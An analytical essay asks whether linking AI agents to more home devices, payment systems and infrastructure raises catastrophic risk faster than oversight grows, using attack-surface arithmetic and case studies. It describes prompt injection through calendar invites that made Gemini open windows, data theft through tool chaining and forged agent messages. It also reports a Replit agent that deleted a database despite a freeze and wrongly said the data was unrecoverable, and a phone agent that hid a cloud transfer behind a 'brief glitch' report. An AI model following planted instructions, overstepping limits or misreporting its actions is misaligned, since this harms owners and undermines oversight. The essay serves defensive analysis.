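# Whether Connecting AI Agents to More Devices Increases Catastrophic Risk Faster Than Oversight Can Grow

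## Agents, connected devices and the argument to be tested

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human involvement. The model is usually a large language model, which by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by passing that text to other programs, which can then search a mailbox, pay an invoice or switch on a boiler. A *connection* is any link that lets an agent read from or act on a device, system or account, and people are making many of them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes agents as increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence.

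The danger of connecting AI agents to more devices depends partly on whether the harm someone could do through those connections grows faster than people's ability to supervise the agents. If it does, the gap widens with more connections, unless operators can close it by limiting what agents may access. Catastrophe here means mass loss of life, prolonged loss of an essential service across a region, or financial loss large enough to threaten the wider system. A burgled house or an emptied bank account does not qualify. Anyone who thinks connected agents raise catastrophic risk therefore has to explain how access to devices such as thermostats could lead to harm on that scale.

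### From a thermostat reading to a command

Home Assistant is free software that runs on a small computer in the house and controls lights, heating and locks from many makers. According to its *Model Context Protocol* page, an owner can connect an AI app such as ChatGPT or Claude, which can then read the current state of the home and control its devices with the tools the owner allows.

Suppose the owner types that she will be home at six and wants the house warm but the bill low. The app gives the model her sentence and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the values it expects. The model doesn't yet have any data about the house, so it writes a request to the tool that reports device states. Home Assistant returns text stating that the living room is at 15 degrees, the car is charging and electricity is expensive until five. The app adds this text to the model's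 input, alongside the owner's sentence. The model then writes two more requests, one to start the heating at five and one to pause the car charger. Home Assistant checks the app's credentials, turns each request into the command that the device's maker specified, sends it, and returns the result as text. The model then either writes more requests or reports to the owner what it has done.

The model controls the thermostat only through ordinary software, which carries every command, so there is always a place to add a check. But the owner's requests and the sensor readings both reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which of them the model should treat as instructions.

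The owner also never mentioned the car. *SMH-Bench (2026)*, a set of tests for home agents, describes a shift from older systems that parsed commands to newer ones that decide from context. This ability is much of their appeal, but it also means the owner cannot list in advance what the agent will do.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for these exchanges. Its specification distinguishes the host (the AI app), the client (a connector inside the app) and the server (a service that offers data or functions). In the example, the AI app is the host and Home Assistant is the server. A server can offer *resources*, which are data to read, and *tools*, which are functions for the model to execute. MCP borrows its approach from an earlier standard that let code editors support many programming languages without a separate connector for every pairing. Linking 10 AI apps to 200 services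 takes 2,000 connectors if each pair needs its own but only 210 with a shared protocol, and connections this easy to add will multiply.

The specification requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and it tells developers to distrust tool descriptions unless they come from a trusted server. It also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these rules. The app's developer therefore determines whether the owner is asked before her car stops charging.

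The link can also run the other way. With Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client*, the home's own agent can use tools from outside services, so an agent that controls a front door may also be reading text that strangers wrote. Owners who find the official link too restrictive can use a community-built version that, according to the hobbyist site SmartHomeScene, lets an AI do significantly more. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) did not use Home Assistant's standard interface for language models because that interface was narrow in scope and excluded administrative tasks. It used custom tools instead, protected them with a temporary access token, and reduced the risk by leaving critical devices out of the test home, which mixed dummy devices with real ones such as a smart light. A household that wants the same freedom will be giving it to an agent that controls real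 locks.

### Devices, plants, payments and two ways to be fooled

The *Internet of Things* (IoT) consists of everyday devices, such as thermostats, locks and car chargers, that someone can read or control over a network. *Operational technology* (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control among the OT systems that can hurt people. CISA and its Australian and other partners warn in joint guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

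An application programming interface, or API, is a set of requests that one program accepts from another. A *financial API* accepts requests to report a balance, start a payment or place a trade. Unlike a change to a thermostat setting, a completed transfer may be impossible to reverse.

In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that targets the agent monitoring a mailbox rather than its owner. Web search results can also contain planted text.

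A *confused deputy* is a trusted program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term is older than AI agents but fits them well. In a scenario from the same guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. An agent can become a confused deputy through prompt injection, a compromised tool, or a plain request from a colleague who has no right to make it.

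### How capable agents are in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their *50% time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

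The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the human testers took. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the human timings were off by as much as people ordinarily differ from one another. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

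AI performance lags on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful, though the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier were clearly below it. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the difference using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimated the length of real-world tasks that models complete 80% of the time at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

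These are mostly software tasks, and none involve controlling physical equipment such as a boiler. Agents could already set a thermostat. Longer horizons let them string many steps together without a person in between, and the reliability figures suggest that some of those steps will be wrong. A supervisor therefore still has good reason to check an agent's actions, and has more of them to check between natural stopping points.

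### The five premises

The argument that connecting agents to more devices raises catastrophic risk faster than oversight can grow runs as follows.

1. Each connection gives an agent another input or another action.
2. Inputs and actions combine, so reachable harm grows faster than the number of devices.
3. Some of the combinations are catastrophic.
4. Oversight capacity grows more slowly than reachable harm.
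5. Restricting permissions does not make up the difference.

*Reachable harm* is the worst damage that anyone steering the agent could do through its connections. *Oversight capacity* is the number of agent actions that people and automated monitors can check in time to stop or undo them.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since a link that neither informs an agent nor lets it act would be pointless. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, saying that every component of an agent system widens its attack surface, which is the set of points where an outsider can put data into the system or cause it to act. Redundancy could count against premise 1. A second temperature sensor in the same room adds very little, and a new connection might replace an older, less secure one.

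Premise 2 is about how fast risk grows as devices are added, and a fair amount of the argument depends on it. An agent with ten inputs and ten actions has 100 routes from something it reads to something it does; with twenty of each it has 400. Most of these routes are harmless, such as those that end in turning on a light. The premise needs cases where devices together allow damage that none allows alone, as when an agent can see through a camera that a house is empty and can also open the door. It would fail if harms merely added up, so that twenty locks were twenty times as bad as one, or if a few dangerous devices accounted for nearly all the damage. It would also be weaker if operators kept agents apart. Dividing the twenty inputs and twenty actions equally among ten agents that cannot influence one another would reduce the 400 routes to 40.

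Premise 3 says only that catastrophic combinations exist, so one convincing example would establish it. The most likely source is *common-mode failure*, in which many separate devices fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or a controller. A bad command to one car charger inconveniences one household, but the same command to a hundred thousand chargers could disrupt the power grid. No study can rule out every combination, but the premise would look weak if researchers who assumed an attacker had extensive control kept finding that protective equipment, payment limits or manual operation kept the damage well below regional scale.

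Premise 4 compares the growth of harm with the growth of oversight, which is difficult because harm is measured in damage and oversight in checked actions. A workable test is whether doubling the number of connections more than doubles the harm that could get past the checkers. Human reviewers are slow to hire and get tired, but automated monitors might scale with the agents they watch. If those monitors proved both cheap to run and hard to fool, premise 4 would be hard to defend. The same would be true if only a small and slowly growing share of actions could do serious damage, since supervisors could then monitor actions such as unlocking doors and ignore those such as switching on lights.

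Premise 5 concerns *permission scope*, the exact set of actions, objects, amounts and times that an agent's access covers. The six agencies evidently think narrow scopes help, since they advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Yet the organisation in their procurement scenario grants broad access "to reduce friction", and the smart-home researchers dropped an interface because it was narrow. So whether the premise holds depends as much on what restrictions people will tolerate as on what the software can enforce. The best evidence against it would be operators who kept scopes narrow as they added connections, still got useful work from their agents, and stopped real attacks by limiting access.

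Some premises matter more to the argument than others. Without premise 2, danger rises only in proportion to the number of devices, and oversight that grew at the same pace could keep up. Without premise 3, there would be a lot of crime and damage but no catastrophe. Without premise 5, the argument becomes a case for good practice, which few would dispute. Even if all five hold, they establish only what could happen. Evidence of how likely it is has to come from incidents and tests.

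### A misused agent and an attacker's own AI

Discussions of AI and infrastructure often merge two dangers that have different remedies. In the first, an operator connects an agent to a device and someone else misuses the agent. The attacker doesn't need technical access to the device, only a way to get the agent to read their text or use a compromised tool. A hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow, so the operator's choices limit the damage. Those permissions also limit the harm an agent can do without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

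In the other, the attacker uses their own AI to find and exploit weaknesses. The target can be a system with no agent, such as a twenty-year-old pump controller that someone left reachable from the internet. Limiting the permissions of the operator's agents or watching their actions does not help against this kind of attack. The defences are the older ones of patching, passwords and keeping critical networks separate. All five premises are about the operator's agents, so an attacker's AI bears on them indirectly, by making any reachable system easier to attack, whether or not it has an agent.

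METR's figures also have different implications in the two cases. A model that succeeds half the time is a poor choice for running a boiler, because the household suffers when it fails. The same model may be good enough for an attacker, since a failed attempt often does the attacker little harm and they can try again.

An attacker's AI can write the planted text that takes over an operator's agent. The agent's permissions then limit what the attacker gains through that agent, but not what the attacker's AI can reach by other routes.

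## What an attack surface is and how it grows with each connection

Whether each connection adds danger, and whether the danger grows faster than the number of devices, depends on what one counts. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) proposed counting the opportunities a system offers attackers instead of the bugs in its code. The count is meant for comparing two versions of a system along the same dimensions. A version with twice the count is more exposed, but not necessarily twice as likely to be attacked successfully.

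### Entry points, exit points and their weights

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing turned this idea into the most cited definition. An *entry point* is a routine that receives data from outside the system, and an *exit point* is one that sends data out. A *channel* is what an attacker uses to connect, such as a network link. An *untrusted data item* is stored data, such as a shared file, that an outsider can write and the system later reads. Manadhata and Wing weight each of these by dividing the damage an attacker could do with it by the effort needed to reach it. For a routine, they estimate the damage from the privileges it runs with and the effort from the access rights an attacker needs first. They then add up the weights separately for routines, channels and data items.

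Suppose a smart lock's unlock command scores 8 for damage and 4 for effort, because the attacker needs the owner's password, while a lamp that anyone on the home network can switch scores 1 for each. Dividing damage by effort gives the lock a weight of 2 and the lamp a weight of 1, so three lamps add more to the total than the lock does. The total is useful for choosing between two similar file servers, a comparison Manadhata and Wing made, but much less useful for deciding whether a house full of lamps is more dangerous than a house with one lock.

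Researchers also disagree about what the term means. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use it and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The review found 48 definitions and sorted the 19 that other works had cited into six themes. Under one theme, an attack surface is a list of available features, so a Windows machine running 50 services has a larger one than a machine running 30. Under another, it is the paths along which data and commands flow. Under a third, only vulnerabilities that users can reach count, so a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface, however many devices its owner connects. One engineer may say that a home with 24 devices has twice the attack surface of a home with 12, and another may say four times, because the first is counting features and the second is counting paths.

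For agents, Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, count the tools visible to the agent at each step that could change something. In their weighted version, a read-only tool scores 0, a tool with reversible effects scores 1, and a tool scores 4 if its effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, or if it moves money. An agent that can read a thermometer, set the heating and pay a bill scores 5, which drops to 1 whenever the software hides the payment tool. The score can therefore change during a task, along with what the agent can do. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that weighting each tool separately misses tools that are harmless alone but could be dangerous in combination with others.

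### Linear growth, quadratic growth and no growth

If twelve devices each supply one input, accept one action and are controlled only by their own apps, there are 12 routes from an input to an action, because hostile data reaching one device can affect only that device. A thirteenth such device adds one route, so the number of routes grows linearly.

If an agent is connected to 12 devices, each with one input and one action, and any input can influence any action, there are 12 × 12, or 144, input-to-action pairs. A thirteenth device adds 25 pairs: one from its own input to its own action, 12 from its input to the older devices' actions, and 12 from the older devices' inputs to its action. The number of pairs grows quadratically, so doubling the devices quadruples the pairs.

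Manadhata and Wing's totals can reflect this if whoever calculates them keeps revising the weights. When an agent that reads a calendar gains control of a door lock, a planted calendar entry can do more damage than before, even though the calendar has not changed. The calendar's weight should go up, as should the weight of every other input the agent reads. An owner who assigns each device a weight only once, when it arrives, will get a total that grows linearly and underestimates the exposure.

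In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) tested whether data can cross between unrelated connections. They altered a sample weather service and connected it to an AI app that also had access to one researcher's bank account. The weather service had no link to the bank, but the agent read the account balance and sent it, with the user's location, to an outside address. No money moved. The app asked for permission before every step, so a suspicious user could have stopped it, but the demonstration assumed the user would approve every step because the requests looked like ordinary personalisation.

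Croce and South conclude that each new service "exponentially expands the attack surface", which is too strong if they mean it literally. Exponential growth would mean that each added service multiplied the total by a fixed factor. Counting every possible subset of services would give that kind of growth, with 4,096 subsets for 12 services and nearly 17 million for 24. But their attack needed only two services, and most larger subsets add nothing to the pairs and short chains they contain. The number of three-tool chains grows as the cube of the number of tools, but many of these chains connect an input to an action it could already reach.

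Attacks on real products often cross from one connection to another. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 attacks on commercial and open agents and classifies each by the security principles it violated. All 11 violated secure information flow, the principle that data from an unknown source should not influence privileged actions or carry secrets out. In one attack, a web page about a software bug led an agent to another site where its user was already logged in, and the agent copied personal details from that site to the attacker. The 11 are a selection of attacks that worked, so they show that such routes exist but give little indication of how common they are.

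Some connections add no pairs. If an agent can already read a calendar and add events to it, a second app that does the same gives it no new inputs or actions. Manadhata and Wing would still count the additional channel, since its software could have flaws of its own, but replacing the old app with the new one might leave the surface unchanged or shrink it. Inputs also differ in how much information they can carry. A thermometer that returns only a number cannot carry a planted instruction, although a false reading could still make the agent turn on the heating. Premise 1 therefore holds for most new devices but not for duplicates or replacements, and the number of connections is a poor measure of the number of distinct inputs and actions.

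### Twelve devices and twenty-four

To estimate losses from the number of pairs, suppose each device has a 1% chance per year of delivering a hostile input, meaning data that succeeds in steering whatever receives it. Suppose also that each device an attacker misuses causes a loss of *L*.

If the devices are isolated, a hostile input causes a loss of only *L*. Twelve devices have an expected yearly loss of 12 × 0.01 × *L*, or 0.12*L*, and 24 have 0.24*L*.

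Now put all 12 under one agent that lets any input reach every device. The chance that none of them delivers a hostile input in a year is 0.99 multiplied by itself 12 times, about 0.886. So there is an 11.4% chance that at least one does, and the attacker can then misuse all 12. The expected loss is

[1 − (0.99)^12] × 12*L* ≈ 1.36*L*,

about 11 times the figure for isolated devices. With 24 devices it is [1 − (0.99)^24] × 24*L*, or about 5.14*L*. Doubling the devices has multiplied the loss by nearly 3.8, because it roughly doubled both the chance of a break-in and the cost of one.

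Dividing the devices among several agents undoes much of this growth. Four agents with three devices each have 4 × 9, or 36, input-to-action pairs, a quarter of the previous 144. Each agent has a 2.97% chance of receiving a hostile input, which would cause a loss of 3*L*. The expected loss for all four is therefore about 0.36*L*, slightly more than a quarter of what it was.

| Devices | Isolated | One agent | Agents with three devices each |
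|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.12*L* | 1.36*L* | 0.36*L* |
| 24 | 0.24*L* | 5.14*L* | 0.71*L* |
| 300 | 3*L* | 285*L* | 8.9*L* |
| 600 | 6*L* | 599*L* | 17.8*L* |

The last column grows linearly because new devices come with new agents. If the household kept its four agents and gave each six devices, the loss would rise from 0.36*L* to 1.40*L*, nearly fourfold again. So dividing devices among agents lowers the loss at any given size, but it slows the growth only if the owner also keeps each agent's group from getting bigger.

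Dividing the devices among several agents affects the worst year more than the average one, and the worst year matters more for catastrophe. One agent connected to all 12 devices has an 11.4% chance of losing them all in a year. If the devices are divided among four independent agents, the chance of losing all 12 falls to about one in 1.3 million.

These figures assume that the agents cannot influence one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what one passes to the next. They warn that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise can spread between them. Four agents that run on the same model and read the same public web page might also all follow instructions planted on that page. Separation can also make the system less useful, because the agent that reads electricity prices may no longer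 be the one that can pause the car charger. A sensible division would let agents that read inputs strangers can write, such as email, take only actions that can do little harm. This could make the system much safer than the count of 36 suggests, but a careless division might let the same agent read email and control the front door.

### What the example assumes

The one-agent column stops growing quadratically at the bottom of the table. Going from 300 devices to 600 multiplies the loss by only 2.1, because the chance of at least one hostile input is already 95% at 300. From there, each new device adds its own potential loss but hardly changes the chance of a break-in, so growth is close to linear again. The loss by then is still about 100 times that of isolated devices. The slowdown assumes that the owner loses *L* at most once a year per device. If every hostile input caused the full loss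 again, as it might with a bank account that refills each month, the expected loss for *n* devices would keep growing quadratically, as 0.01 × *n*² × *L*.

Assuming that devices are compromised independently favors premise 2. Suppose instead that all 12 devices share one flaw, so that all of them deliver hostile inputs in 1% of years and none do in the rest. The expected loss under one agent is then 0.12*L*, the same as for isolated devices, because the attacker already has everything the agent could give them. Shared flaws make the agent less important, but they also mean that isolated devices can fail together, which matters a great deal for power grids.

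The assumption of equal losses matters more. If misusing a door lock causes a loss of *L* and the other 11 devices are sensors whose misuse causes none, the expected loss under one agent is 0.114*L*. Adding another 12 sensors raises it to 0.214*L*, slightly less than double. Expected loss therefore grows quadratically only if hostile inputs and damaging actions increase together, which does not happen in a household that adds mainly sensors or mainly lamps. However, misusing two devices together can cause a greater loss than the sum of misusing each alone, as with a camera and a door lock under one agent.

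The example also assumes that hostile inputs always succeed. If the agent resisted nine out of ten, the expected loss with 12 devices would drop from 1.36*L* to 0.14*L*, slightly more than for isolated devices. With 24 devices, it would be 0.57*L*, compared with 0.24*L* for isolated ones. To keep the expected loss no higher than for isolated devices, the agent can follow only about one hostile input in 12 when it controls 12 devices and about one in 24 when it controls 24, so its resistance has to improve in proportion to the number of devices.

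The system probably can't resist every attack, because the part that decides what to allow is itself a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if this model correctly refuses 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who searches systematically for wording that works may need fewer attempts.

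### Whether counting paths measures risk

A critic could accept this arithmetic and still object that most of the 144 pairs will never cause harm. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection precise. It studies *skills*, reusable packages of instructions and functions for agents, and defines the risk of a path through several skills as the chance that the agent follows it multiplied by the chance that following it causes harm. Under this definition, paths that no agent ever follows add no risk, however many there are.

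In one test, they paired a read-only skill that finds something, such as a device or an account permission, with a skill that can change it. They tested 150 such pairs in a mock environment and counted a trial as harmful only if the agent used the second skill on what the first had found. Agents caused no harm with only the finding skill, and caused harm in 1.4% of trials with only the changing skill. When agents had both skills and no instruction to chain them harmfully, the average across nine models was 33.6%. This is good evidence for the mechanism behind premise 2, since agents rarely caused harm unless they had both skills.

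The models behind this average caused harm in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Opus 4.5) to 91.5% (DeepSeek-V4). Every model faced the same pairs, so the number of paths can't explain the differences between them. Newer versions did not always do better. GPT-5.5 caused harm in 48.1% of trials, compared with 4.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. A model that did well on one type of path could also do badly on another. In a separate test of whether agents would install harmful software, Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 401 times when it got the request directly, but complied all 401 times after another skill had endorsed the software.

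Counting paths can also exaggerate risk if each path is treated as a separate chance of harm. Xie and colleagues write the chance that at least one of *N* paths causes harm as 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, where *r* is the average risk of a path, but caution that they use the formula for accounting and don't claim that real failures are independent. In the household, failures are not independent, because one hostile calendar entry opens all 12 pairs that begin at the calendar. Giving each of the 144 pairs its own 1% chance of a break-in per year would put the total at 76%. The correct figure is 11.4%, because only the 12 inputs carry separate 1% chances.

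A better count would include only the paths an attacker could use. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, presents a graph of how planted content could lead to a harmful action, marking what each step requires and where a defence could interrupt it. It also proposes measures taken from records of what agents do, such as the rate of unsafe actions. These measures reflect risk better than a count of pairs does, but they describe the agent as it is today, and an owner deciding whether to connect a thirteenth device needs to know what will happen afterwards. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this can be hard to foresee when nothing limits how an agent combines its tools.

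*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest count of tools that could be used in an attack. It examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, looking for those that could be used in one type of data theft, in which an agent reads planted text, collects private data and sends it out. Only 8.7% of the tools qualified, though 27.2% of the servers had at least one. Two tools chosen at random would both qualify less than 1% of the time, but people don't choose tools at random. Tools for reading email or searching the web are popular for the same abilities that the attack requires.

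If only 1% of pairs are dangerous, the risk is lower, but doubling the devices still quadruples the number of dangerous pairs as long as that percentage stays the same. The objection defeats premise 2 only if the percentage halves each time the number of devices doubles. Xie and colleagues tested skills two at a time, so their results don't show whether this happens. It might happen in a household that connects its door lock and bank account early and then adds mostly lamps. There is less reason to expect it in a company that keeps giving the same agent more suppliers' documents to read and more accounts to pay from.

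## How an agent comes to misuse a device or tool

Access to a device does damage only when an agent misuses it, and most agents with access to a door lock will never open it for a burglar. Access leads to misuse in two main ways. An outsider may steer the agent, usually by getting it to read something, or the agent may go beyond what its user wanted while trying to finish its task. These problems need different remedies. Keeping strangers' text away from an agent that controls a lock helps prevent the first, but it doesn't stop an agent from going too far when following its owner's instructions.

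### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Google's Gemini assistants can read a user's email and calendar and control lights, boilers and windows through Google Home. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested whether a stranger could use the calendar to control the boiler. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up, Gemini also read the planted instructions and followed them. The attacker needed the victim's email address, but not a password or access to the home.

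The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. Some only showed the user false or offensive content, while others deleted calendar events or copied emails. In the scenarios with physical effects, Gemini opened the windows and switched on the boiler. It also launched other apps on the phone, which let an invitation start a Zoom video stream of the user. An assistant that can open apps can trigger whatever those apps do, including apps like Zoom that a user would probably not think to list among the things they had connected to Gemini.

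Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as High to Critical, using a method they adapted from car security. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, timing, knowledge, preparation and user involvement the attack requires. An attack that works at any time and needs only an ordinary laptop, no expertise and less than a day's preparation scores 3 on four of these factors. If it also requires the victim's email address and a routine question from the victim, it scores 2 on the other two. The average is 16/6, or about 2.7, which counts as very likely. An attack this likely would rate as High if it switched on a boiler and Very High if it opened a window, since a burglar might climb in. It would be Critical if it cost the user more than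 $10,000 or endangered their life.

"Likelihood" here means how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it, and the top of the scale describes a loss to one person. The ratings are therefore good evidence that these attacks were easy and could be serious for the victim, but they are little evidence of catastrophic risk unless one attacker can reach a great many homes. The study didn't test that, because the researchers attacked only their own accounts. Sending an invitation to a thousand addresses takes hardly more effort than sending it to one, though Google would have a better chance of spotting a thousand copies of the same text.

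The researchers reported the techniques to Google in February 2025, and it asked for 90 days to respond. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14. It also said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that detects planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such defences could reduce the risks to between Very Low and Medium. For windows and boilers, the confirmations probably matter most, because they require the user to approve any action the invitation triggers, but they help only if the user reads what they are approving. The assistants ran on models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, so the results may not carry over to newer ones.

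### Forged messages in a working home

An outsider can also steer an agent without fooling its model. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the messages that home agents send one another and leaves out prompt injection.

Their testbed was a home system they used every day. A Mac mini ran the coordinating agent on Claude Opus 4.6, an Android phone ran a mobile agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a small Intel computer ran a third agent on GPT-5.2 and passed commands to Home Assistant. Together the agents controlled 13 devices: five lights, three switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone. The agents communicated through MQTT, a protocol common in IoT equipment. Programs post messages to a central *broker*, which delivers them to subscribers. MQTT's designers intended it for data such as sensor readings, but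 agents also use it to send orders.

Over 150 trials, an average of 117 milliseconds passed between an agent's command and confirmation that a light had changed, and 95% of trials took less than 152 milliseconds. Delivering the message took about 36 milliseconds, reading the light's current state 29, changing it 28 and confirming the change 24. Zhan and colleagues conclude that automated monitoring in real time is feasible. A door lock takes about 500 milliseconds to move and a motorised valve one or two seconds, so a monitor could receive the record while the bolt was still moving.

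The monitor would then have about 380 milliseconds to decide that the command was wrong and stop it. A fixed rule against unlocking the door at night could act that fast, but a person couldn't, and a language model that had to read the context first would often be too slow. The researchers didn't build a monitor to test this, and their testbed had no lock or valve. The 117 milliseconds came from lights, which have already changed by the time the confirmation arrives. Holding each risky command until something has approved it would be safer because the check would have no deadline, though it would add a short delay.

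The speed matters more if the command is fake. When the agents cooperated, all 100 commands that the researchers audited included a sender, a time, an identifier and the details of the action. The researchers then tried four kinds of bad message, and the broker accepted them all: one with no sender, one under another agent's name, a repeat of an old command, and one posted directly to a safety-critical channel. Anyone with the broker's credentials, including a single compromised agent, could therefore send commands under another agent's name, and the log would attribute them to that agent.

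These tests had an unplanned side effect. After the forged messages, the coordinating agent began treating the whole channel as hostile and refused real commands from its operator, who had to resolve the problem through the messaging app Telegram. An outsider who could post to the channel might therefore be able to lock an owner out of their own controls without taking over any agent. Ordinary automation software has a comparable problem, because it would have kept obeying all commands, including the forged ones.

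Engineers in other fields solved most of these problems long ago. They sign messages so that the recipient can verify the sender, they reject repeated messages, and they limit which programs may post to which channels. Zhan and colleagues found none of these protections in the open-source agent frameworks they used, and they did not test how well the protections would work there.

Researchers measured how long an agent on a phone could go unwatched by cutting the phone's Wi-Fi and waiting for it to reconnect over a USB link. The gap lasted 35.7 seconds. Nearly all of that time was spent restoring the network, as the messaging software itself reconnected in about 9 milliseconds. During the gap, nobody could send the agent commands, receive its logs or monitor it. An attacker who could disrupt the network could create such a gap on purpose.

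But the lost connection also cut the agent off from the broker, which carried every command to the lights, so in this testbed the agent could do little to the house until it reconnected. An action just before the connection drops is more dangerous, because its record arrives more than half a minute late. An agent with another route to the devices would also be a problem. The researchers later added an agent on a second phone that operates device makers' own apps, and it would not depend on the broker in the same way.

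In another test, the researchers sent the phone's agent more sensor data than it could process, and its software passed the data to a cloud provider without notifying anyone. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and the researchers found the transfer by capturing network traffic. It's hard to say how much privacy the household lost, because the researchers describe a testbed that already sent model requests to cloud providers. But the system changed where it sent data and left no record that an owner would have noticed.

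Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that all of these results come from one home with three computers, one broker, one private network and one home platform. They consider 35.7 seconds an upper bound, because the USB link is mainly a developers' tool and an ordinary phone would switch to a mobile network instead, probably in less time. The other timings could also be quite different with other equipment. It is safer to generalise from the forged messages, because they would work on any broker that lacks the same checks.

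The study's broadest conclusion is that where agents run and how they communicate matter more to security than any protection in the model. The study can't support that comparison because it excluded attacks on the model. Xie and colleagues did vary the model while keeping the tools identical, and they found very large differences in harm.

### One credential and 7,000 vacuums

When Zhan and colleagues expanded their testbed to five agents, broadcasting a message to all of them took 35 milliseconds, no longer than sending it to one. A forged order can spread just as easily over a channel shared by thousands of households, which is roughly what software engineer Sammy Azdoufal discovered in February 2026.

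Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum's app communicated with DJI's servers, and then connected to them with his own device's credential. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He had access to live camera feeds, microphones and floor plans of strangers' homes, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). A social media post quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* puts the number above 10,000 and says he could have driven them around. DJI told reporters that it had fixed the flaw and that nobody appeared to have misused any user data, according to DroneDJ (2026).

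No AI agent was running the vacuums, and none had been tricked. Azdoufal used his own valid credential, although Zhan and colleagues cite the case as a breach through compromised credentials. DJI's server checked that he was a customer but not which vacuum was his.

The case matters for agents because the missing check was on DJI's server, outside the owners' control. Suppose an owner had connected a Romo to an AI agent and limited the agent to that one vacuum. The agent's software would have enforced the limit, but DJI's server would not have, so anyone who took over the agent and obtained its credential could have looked into thousands of homes. All 7,000 owners could have followed all the advice about permissions and still been exposed by one company's mistake.

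This is a mild form of common-mode failure. A shared flaw may not change the average loss per household much, but it turns thousands of small losses spread over years into one large loss on a single day. It also helps the defence, since DJI could protect every owner by correcting its own servers. A flaw in vacuums with cameras is a privacy disaster, but not a catastrophe in the sense used here. The same flaw at a company that controls car chargers or heat pumps would be more worrying, because many of those devices together draw a lot of power.

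### A deleted database and a gym booking

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database with no outsider involved. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. By his account, which he posted as he worked, he had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. It still deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that he could not get the data back, but he restored it himself.

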